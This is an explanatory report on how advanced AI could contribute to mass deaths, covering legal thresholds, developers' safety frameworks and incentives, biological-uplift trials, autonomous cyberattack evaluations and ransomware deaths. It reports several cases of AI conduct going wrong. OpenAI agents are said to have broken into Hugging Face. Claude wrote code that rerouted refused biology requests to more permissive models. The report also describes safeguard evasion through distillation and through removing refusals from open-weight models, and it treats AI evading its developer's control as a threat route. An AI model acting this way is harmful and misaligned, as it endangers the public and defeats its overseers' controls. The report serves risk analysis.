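# AI-enabled mass loss of life and the incentives of the leading AI developers

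## What counts as a catastrophe, and what it means for incentives to match human values

Advanced AI systems could contribute to the deaths of a great many people at once, and a handful of companies largely decide how much of that risk to run. The technical question is how an AI system could help to kill on a large scale, and how likely that is. The economic question is whether these companies gain or lose by keeping the risk to a level the public would accept.

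The leading AI developers, often called frontier developers, are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. A model is a program that gets its abilities from training on huge amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Few companies are in this group. In June 2026 Anthropic, itself a developer, proposed rules that would apply only to companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies above that line as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta.

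OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their revenue by selling access to their models. Individuals pay monthly for a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, and businesses pay by use to run a model inside their own software. Google and Meta can also draw on advertising revenue. A finished model brings in no subscriptions or fees until it is released, so each extra month of testing delays that income.

The heads of these companies have warned of the danger themselves. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as Down To Earth noted in September 2026. The statement gave no probability, did not explain how extinction would come about and committed the signatories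 to nothing, but after signing it they could not easily claim that they had not seen the danger.

Alarm about AI grew in 2026, and much of it came from employees. In July, hundreds of people working in AI signed a call for a slowdown, according to Down To Earth. That summer a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He feared that a group of AI agents could take control of the internet within six to twelve months, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US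 lawmakers*. President Trump dismissed such calls as "negative forces".

All of this alarm was about what might happen. The law firm Baker Botts reviewed the incidents that the leading developers had disclosed and found no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 5 November 2026).

### Fifty deaths or thousands

The $1 billion in that finding comes from statute. California enacted the first of the relevant laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, has the full text. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

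- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York legislators first set a higher threshold than California's, defining "critical harm" in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*,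 repeats California's definition almost word for word. It also excludes a fall in the value of shares from property damage, so investors' losses on their shares cannot by themselves make an event a "catastrophe".

The 50-person threshold has since become usual in Washington too. *Frontier Act section by section* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) gives it for a bill in the House of Representatives, and Anthropic's June proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), recommended California's definition. The draft federal bill that Anthropic then took to Congress in October is private, so its wording is public only through press reports. According to the reports CNA relayed, the draft uses the same 50 people and $1 billion to set the point at which the government could have a model blocked. The risk would have to be imminent as well as foreseeable, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or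 a model evading its developer's controls. A model that might plausibly help somebody kill that many people in two years' time looks like a catastrophic risk under California's definition, but probably would not justify a halt under the draft because the danger is not imminent.

OpenAI set a far higher bar. Its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is about "severe harm", which a footnote defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explained there that it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had the same economic threshold, but it used the phrase "many individuals" instead of "thousands" and expressly included existential risk, which the newer footnote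 does not mention.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy the law. It sets the threshold for catastrophe at 50 deaths or $1 billion, and OpenAI notes that its main policy may define the term differently.

| Text | What the threshold marks | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion, property |
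| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion, property |
| FRONTIER Act, House bill | Catastrophic risk | 50 or more dead or seriously injured | $1 billion or more, property |
| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | Risk that could justify blocking a model | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Systemic risk | More than 50 dead | $1 billion, property |
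| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions, whole economy |

A chemical attack that killed 500 people and did little economic damage would count as a catastrophe under both state laws but not as "severe harm" under OpenAI's main policy.

Neither state's statutory definition distinguishes an incident with 51 victims from an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A developer that cared only about staying below the statutory threshold would have no additional reason to fear the larger event. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to the scale of the risk, but this is a hope about developers' conduct, and the definition itself sets a single threshold.

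### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. OpenAI, for example, tracks three areas in its *Preparedness Framework*: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An area qualifies only if there is a plausible causal path to severe harm, tests can measure the capability, and the harm would not be possible with the tools that existed in about 2021. The harm must also be immediate or irreparable.

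OpenAI describes two levels of capability for each area, High and Critical. In biology, a model is at High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Specialists call this added help uplift. A model is at Critical if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's policy allows the release of a High model only with safeguards, meaning limits on what the model will do or who may use it. A Critical model must also have safeguards during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate ones. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time, for cybersecurity.

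The people who apply the policy work for OpenAI, which earns money from releasing the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California now requires the largest developers to publish one. Anthropic and OpenAI each have both a voluntary policy and a framework for complying with the law. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it welcomed the legal requirement because, it said, developers could no longer quietly abandon such commitments "as competition intensifies". Anthropic thereby conceded that competition might otherwise tempt companies to abandon them.

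### Misuse, reliance and loss of control

AI could contribute to mass death in three ways. In **misuse**, an AI system helps someone who intends to kill, for example by correcting their mistakes in making a weapon. In **reliance**, an institution uses an AI system where errors can be lethal, such as in a hospital, a power grid or a military command, and the system makes a mistake. In **loss of control**, AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop them in time. These can combine; for example, an agent that escaped its developer's control could attack software that a hospital relies on.

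California's definition fits misuse and loss of control fairly well, and the legislators' findings in AGORA's copy name both "malicious uses and malfunctions". It fits harm from reliance on AI badly. If a model misdirected aircraft under a human controller's supervision and 300 people died, those deaths would not, on a plain reading, be a "catastrophic risk". Nobody was building a weapon, the model did not evade human control, a human was overseeing it, and the statute's list of crimes includes murder and assault but not offences of carelessness. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and therefore much military use. Because the harm must come from one incident, a thousand separate deaths from the same bad medical advice would not count.

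The routes matter for incentives because they differ in who besides the developer can be blamed for the deaths. After a misuse attack, the attacker can be blamed, and after a failure of reliance, so can the customer who chose to trust the system. The developer is clearly the party closest to the harm only when it loses control of its own model, and even then the New York State Senate's text preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

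### Whose values, and whose rewards

An incentive is aligned when the choice that pays the developer best is also the best choice under the stated human values. The narrow value considered here is that nobody should expose people to a greater risk of mass death than those people would accept. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example below treats a risk as acceptable when removing it would cost more than the harm it could cause.

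In a hypothetical example, a developer can delay a release to repair a safeguard. The delay would cost it $1 billion in sales and lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The expected harm avoided is $10 billion, ten times the cost, so the delay is clearly worthwhile for the world. But if the developer has only $100 billion to lose, the delay saves it just $100 million in expected losses and leaves it $900 million worse off. Its incentive is misaligned even if it has no bad intentions and judges the odds correctly. Deaths are hard to price in dollars, but a higher price on each life would only widen the gap between the harm to the world and the loss to the developer.

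Discussions of AI safety often confuse whether a developer's incentives match human values with whether its model or its staff have good values. Researchers usually use "alignment" to mean the work of making AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its published rules for model behaviour around five values, including honesty and minimising harm, and conceded that its current models do not yet fully reflect them. Good values in the model or the staff do not determine what the company is rewarded for. If anything, the company's rewards influence the model's values, because they affect how much time and money it spends on alignment.

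It is therefore possible that good people are working under bad incentives, and there is some reason to take that answer seriously. Down To Earth quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher who has stayed at Anthropic: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." The article, by an academic psychologist, offers three reasons why people with such beliefs keep building AI. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, they think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and they assume a less responsible rival would build it first if they stopped. He considers the last reason perhaps the most important. This is one outsider's reading of other people's motives, and an outsider can't easily tell the three reasons apart. Only the last is about incentives, since a person could hold the other two even if there were no competitors.

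The author also expects that companies will replace the employees who resign over safety. If he is right, a resignation is good evidence of the employee's values but does little to change the company's incentives. Resignations would change those incentives if the people leaving were so hard to replace that losing them hurt the company more than slowing down would.

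## Biological and chemical weapons

People who worry about AI-enabled mass death cite an engineered pandemic more often than any other route, because an infectious agent spreads by itself. A bomb or a poison kills roughly in proportion to the amount made and delivered, so a very large death toll takes a very large programme. A small group that started a contagious infection could in principle cause as many deaths as a war. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) give the 1918 pandemic, which killed between 50 and 100 million people, as an example of a global catastrophe. They worry that AI might help one motivated person do what used to take teams of experts and significant resources.

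Chemical weapons and toxins (poisons that living things make) do not spread from person to person. An attack with them could kill more than 50 people, which would meet California's threshold, but the attacker would have to make and deliver enough for every victim. Developers usually assess biological and chemical risks together, though most of the public evidence is about biology.

### The steps of an attack

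For an attack to succeed, someone must want to carry it out, plan it, acquire what the plan requires, produce the agent and release it, and the agent must then spread. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, marks the point where planning turns into physical work. A chatbot can do a great deal before that point, but afterwards it can mostly only advise someone doing the work by hand.

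If a person already has the intent and has a 50% chance of success at each of the five remaining steps, their chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If an AI system raises the chance of success to 80% at two of the steps, the overall chance rises to 0.8² × 0.5³, or 8%. That is more than two and a half times as high, even though the AI did not help with the other three steps. These percentages are only illustrative, and nobody has good figures for the real ones.

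An attack that requires several steps is no more likely to succeed than its hardest step. If an attacker has a 1% chance of producing the agent, the attack has at most a 1% chance of success, even if AI makes every other step certain. Much of the debate about AI and biological weapons is therefore about which step is hardest and whether a model helps with it.

The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, so that succeeding at one doesn't change the chance of succeeding at the next. That is unlikely, because someone with the skill for one step probably has some of the skill for the others. Suppose half of all would-be attackers are competent and pass each step 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average at every step is still 50%, but about 30% of the attackers now get through all five, nearly all of them from the competent half. An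 average over all attackers can therefore badly understate the danger from the few who are competent.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the greater danger comes from many weak actors or a few powerful ones. They assumed that powerful actors are much rarer, and that an actor's chance of completing each step of an attack rises with its power along an S-shaped curve. In their model, the likely culprit is a powerful actor when an attack requires many steps. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits. If AI lets a novice skip a step, it could therefore change who is most likely to attack as well as how likely an attack is.

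Montague (2023) replied that developing a biological agent capable of very great harm still requires a large, recognisable research programme, and that governments should concentrate on detecting such programmes. The disagreement is largely about whether technology has reduced the steps needed to develop such an agent. If Montague is right, a funded laboratory using a chatbot is a greater concern than a novice using one.

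*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls past bioterrorism extremely rare and attributes this mostly to technological limits. On that view, many people would attempt an attack if the means were widely available. The historical record can't settle this, because people who expect to fail may never form a plan, and they can't be distinguished in the record from people who never wanted to kill anyone.

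### From written tests to the laboratory

AI models already beat specialists on written tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. It excludes explicitly hazardous material.

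A newer and narrower test covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential as weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for Beam and twelve other models, which ranged from 48.3% to 61%, compared with 31% for human experts. Beam scored highest, which is a reason for some caution because its own developer ran the test. Even the lowest-scoring model beat the experts, so this kind of knowledge is no longer confined to one or two companies.

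None of this shows that a person can use the information a model contains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems that could be solved at a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, but the tasks involved no laboratory work.

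*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no hands-on experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without the classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) that developers put on their public products, so the participants could get more out of them than ordinary customers could.

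Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, which were the trial's main measure. This difference could easily be due to chance.

There were some signs that AI helped. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people had finished, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, is consistent with AI having no effect, although the estimated probability of at least some benefit was about 85%.

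For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task would wrongly give nearly 3. Applying 1.32 to the 6.6% who finished without AI gives just under 9%, and applying the upper end of its interval gives under 16%. If production were that hard for a novice, the chance of completing the whole chain would be low however good the plan was.

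The trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few participants did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Participants also had only 39 four-hour sessions, or about four full working weeks, while someone intent on mass murder could spend years. On the other hand, the researchers spared participants some problems that an attacker would have to solve. They supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work and left out acquiring materials.

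Other results from the trial may help explain why AI did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. On one task the models often gave wrong answers, and novices may not have known enough to spot them. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues accept that written tests may exaggerate how much AI helps untrained people, but also that more practised users might have got more help from the same models.

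No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of this kind with 2026 models.

### Is hands-on skill still the bottleneck?

The argument for being less worried is that people learn laboratory skills, such as keeping cells alive and noticing contamination, through practice, and text is a poor substitute. A fourfold gain at the computer but an uncertain 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory is about what one would expect if this were true.

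The simplest opposing argument is that the models in the trial are old. The Anthropic models included Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic now writes that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It no longer gives that assurance about its current models. OpenAI has worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on a test of how a model proposes laboratory experiments, analyses the results and revises its ideas. A model that can learn from failed experiments might help a novice in ways that a written protocol can't.

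The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase is roughly what one would expect, since causing an outbreak takes more than laboratory skill and some outbreaks would have nothing to do with AI.

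A trial of novices doesn't measure how much AI helps experts. A trained biologist already has the hands-on skill that novices lack, can tell a good answer from a bad one, and knows what to ask next. Such a person may be limited mainly by specialist knowledge or time, and a model can provide the knowledge and save time. The expert is also arguably the more dangerous user, for the reason given in the 90% and 10% example.

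Finally, a person can sometimes pay for skill. Commercial laboratories do experimental work for customers, and more of that work is being automated. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their estimate to AI systems with tools for automating laboratory work. But a laboratory can ask questions and refuse the job. A person who hires one no longer needs the skill but has to deceive the laboratory, and how hard that is depends on how carefully it checks its customers.

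The need for hands-on skill is therefore a good reason to doubt that a lone novice could have carried out an attack with the AI of 2025. It gives much less reason to doubt that a trained group could do so with the AI of 2026, and public evidence is scarcest for that case.

### Anthropic's two levels

Anthropic uses two levels that match this division between novices and experts. At CB-1, a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy known chemical or biological weapons. At CB-2, a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. These levels resemble the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

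Anthropic treats several of its models as having reached CB-1 because it cannot rule the danger out. It treats none as having reached CB-2. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, Anthropic judges that the model gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make biological or chemical weapons. A system card is the document that reports a model's safety tests.

It is harder to tell whether a model has reached the upper level, CB-2, because the distinction between helping experts a good deal and replacing the rarest of them leaves much to the assessor's judgement. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that it was below CB-2. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the successor, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's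 *System Card* (2026) for that release describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk biology.

In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed with the September decision that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they were dissatisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The decision rested mainly on the opinions of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which may have made the model look weaker than it is. They also found no sign that anyone outside the company had checked the chemical and biological assessment, although Anthropic had given outsiders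 a version of the model to test for other dangers.

The last complaint is the most relevant to incentives. Anthropic, like OpenAI, judges its own models, and a finding of CB-2 would presumably bring tighter restrictions and reduce its sales. Its conclusion may still be right, but an outside check was possible here.

### Who has been asking

Tests measure what people could do with a model, while *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) gave some evidence of what people try to do. Anthropic believed it was the first to publish such evidence about biological weapons. The report described five cases from Anthropic's platform. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm.

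The most troubling case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, to be hosted by a military institute, aimed to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave dozens of researchers covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not operate. When Claude refused a request, the service could send it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The operator later changed the service to send biology questions directly to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change after the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

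In another case a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a virus with pandemic potential. The classifiers kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help largely clerical. A third person had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help strengthen one. The last two cases concerned toxins, and the work went ahead almost unhindered.

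The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* described these cases as "potential plots", which is stronger than the evidence supports. Work that leads to vaccines can look exactly like work that leads to weapons, and Anthropic said it could not tell which it was seeing. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company takes its cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want American models and will evade controls to get them, not that an attack is imminent. That seems a fair reading, though nobody outside Anthropic can check the cases.

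The users in these cases had laboratories and training, and at least some had state support. They are closer to the powerful actors in Sandberg and Nelson's model than to the lone novice people usually imagine, and many of the safeguards are designed for that novice.

### Filters and vetted access

Developers rely first on training a model to refuse dangerous requests and on separate classifiers that monitor the conversation and block what gets past the refusals. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic lists several further safeguards, including monitoring after the fact, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

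Filters work best on known dangers. Anthropic designed its biology classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and the classifier blocked what it was meant to in the two virus cases from May. It allowed the toxin research because that work concerned new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. A stricter filter would have blocked it, along with a lot of legitimate drug research. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't both allow the benefit and prevent the harm when it can't reliably tell what the user intends.

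A filter on one model also doesn't stop people from using another. When the service rerouted refused requests, the careful developer lost traffic to a more permissive one and the research continued, which weakens the incentive to refuse. A refusal reduces the risk only to the extent that the next model the user tries also refuses or is less able to help.

Anthropic prefers vetted access, in which the most capable biology tools go only to users whose identity and institution the developer has checked. This should stop most novices. It is less effective against fraud, as shown by the operator who returned within days under new identities, and less effective still against a real scientist at a real institute, because vetting can establish where people work but not what their work is for. Anthropic itself cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers on biological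 weapons. Most of them believed that their work was basic or defensive, so they could have passed a developer's checks by answering honestly.

### Training data and open-weight models

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less to reveal if somebody gets around its refusals. But the same material may be useful for medicine. Leaving it out may also achieve little in a very capable model, which can read a missing paper if a user supplies it and can reason from the general biology that remains.

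Anthropic's work on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, gives a further reason for doubt. The resulting model does not inherit the stronger model's safeguards, but Anthropic found that it can help with dangerous biology even when the answers contain little about the subject, apparently because general reasoning ability carries over. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories have distilled its models without permission, and it attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping unauthorized distillation, but the safety concern does not depend on its motives.

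Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are the largest gap in these defences. When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer cannot ban their account or use classifiers to monitor the conversation. Users can also remove the model's refusals with a modest amount of further training. Overall, the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only about four months, though the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

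If the general figure holds for biology, a safeguard on a frontier model keeps a given capability from the public for about four months, after which anyone can get it without the safeguard. Governments and laboratories can use the delay to prepare. But the developer pays the full cost of the safeguard for only temporary protection, which weakens its incentive to spend more. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few measures that can keep working after a model's weights are released, so it may matter more for open-weight models than for closed frontier models.

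### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The remaining constraint is the screening of DNA orders. Many of the companies that make DNA to order for laboratories compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* favours this kind of screening, together with better safeguards on AI models and more government intelligence work, because it obstructs people with few resources of their own. Screening takes place when someone tries to buy the physical material, so it works in the same way whether the buyer used Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook.

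Screening fails if an attacker can find a supplier that doesn't do it. A list of known threats may also miss a new one, which is the kind of weapon CB-2 covers, and customer checks, like vetted access, have difficulty catching an attacker who is a genuine scientist. Where no law requires screening, suppliers face an incentive much like that of the AI developers, because a company that checks its orders pays for the staff and the delay, while a company that doesn't can charge less.

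## Cyberattacks and military uses

A cyberattack does not require the hands-on laboratory skill that novices in biology lack. An AI agent can find a weakness in a network and do the damage without a person doing any physical work. But a cyberattack rarely kills anyone directly. It has to disable something that keeps people alive, and keep it disabled until the backups fail too.

### From intrusion to death

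An attacker must first gain access to a network, then move from the entry point to critical systems, such as a hospital's patient records or a power station's controls. Disrupting those systems causes an outage. Whether anyone dies depends on how long the outage lasts and what backups people have.

A hospital hit by a cyberattack can go back to paper records and send ambulances elsewhere. In a power cut it can run generators, and most people at home can manage for several hours. A water utility has stored water, and its staff can often run the plant by hand. All of these backups run down with time. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but the utilities restored it within hours. In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texas homes without power, many of them for days in freezing weather, and the state's health department counted 246 storm-related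 deaths.

SecureWorld (2024), a trade publication, describes a lawsuit over the death of a baby born in 2019 at an Alabama hospital whose computers were down after a cyberattack. Staff could not see the fetal heart monitors on their usual screens and missed that the umbilical cord was around the baby's neck. The baby died nine months later of the resulting brain injury. The attending doctor wrote in a text message that she would have delivered the baby by caesarean section if she had seen the readout. The hospital denied responsibility and settled the lawsuit.

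AI models help mainly with the part of this chain up to the disruption. What happens afterwards depends more on repair crews, generator fuel and nurses.

### What the models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network for AI agents to attack. A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

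AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the type of computer that runs a power station or a water plant.

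With only ten attempts each, the gap between three successes and six could be luck. A long chain of steps also makes small improvements look large. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at about 96% of steps would finish three times in ten, and one that succeeded at about 98% would finish six times in ten.

The simulations were also easier than most real networks. AISI gave the models network access at the start, so they did not have to break in. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The network of a small hospital or water utility may well be weakly defended.

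AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI can't tell by how much because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours.

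OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is stronger still, and is the first model the company has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, the company wrote a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

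Irregular, which tested Astra separately, was more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two assessments are compatible if breaking one well-protected program is easier than getting through a whole organisation's defences unnoticed. They may also use "hardened" differently.

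OpenAI's finding is easier to believe than a finding of safety would be, because the designation required the company to restrict its own product. This argument is limited because a reputation for power can also help sell a model.

Like the safeguards on biology, the restrictions give only temporary protection. AISI found that the best open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released earlier in 2025. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model comparable to Astra by about the spring of 2027.

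### How many people cyberattacks have killed

The best evidence comes from ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

The researchers could not simply compare patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had already left, because people still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker. So they made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted one difference from the other. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the gap between the two groups would have been the same at both sets of hospitals without an attack.

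Neprash and colleagues estimate that the attacks raised the share of these patients who died in hospital by 1.27 percentage points compared with similar hospitals elsewhere in the state, and by 1.40 points compared with hospitals attacked later. Since about 3.7% of patients in the sample died in hospital, that is an increase of 34% to 38%, or about 13 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients. The standard error of the first estimate implies a wide 95% interval, from about 0.4 to 2.1 points.

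In an earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay put the first figure at only 0.77 points, so the result is fairly sensitive to how they did the analysis. They also found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days. Some of the patients who died in hospital might therefore have died soon afterwards anyway, but a real effect could also be too small to detect over the longer period.

SecureWorld reports that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients over the six years, or roughly ten a year. The figure is rough because the article predates the published estimates and attributes the finding to a different paper by the same team, and because the count excludes everyone not on Medicare. Even if the true total were ten times as high, it would be in the hundreds, far below the death toll of the 1918 pandemic.

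### What would have to change

The toll is so low partly because attackers have usually hit one hospital or one chain at a time. Nearby hospitals took in most of the patients the attacked hospitals could not treat, and Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths at those nearby hospitals. Patient numbers at the attacked hospitals recovered within about three weeks. Another reason is that ransomware gangs want money, and killing patients earns them nothing and attracts the police.

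If a cyberattack on hospitals causes 13 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, it would need to affect just under 4,000 patients to cause 50 deaths, California's threshold for a catastrophe. The largest attack in the draft's data hit 22 hospitals, so a single attack on a big chain could plausibly reach that threshold. Nobody could identify which 50 patients would otherwise have lived, so these deaths would be much harder to blame on anyone than deaths from a bomb.

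If an attack hit hospitals with 500,000 patients, roughly the number in American hospitals on an ordinary day, the same rate would give about 6,500 deaths. That estimate might be too high, because most Medicare patients are old and younger patients are less likely to die. It might also be much too low, because there would be no unaffected hospital nearby to take patients in. Thousands of deaths would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but would still be a tiny fraction of the toll of a severe pandemic.

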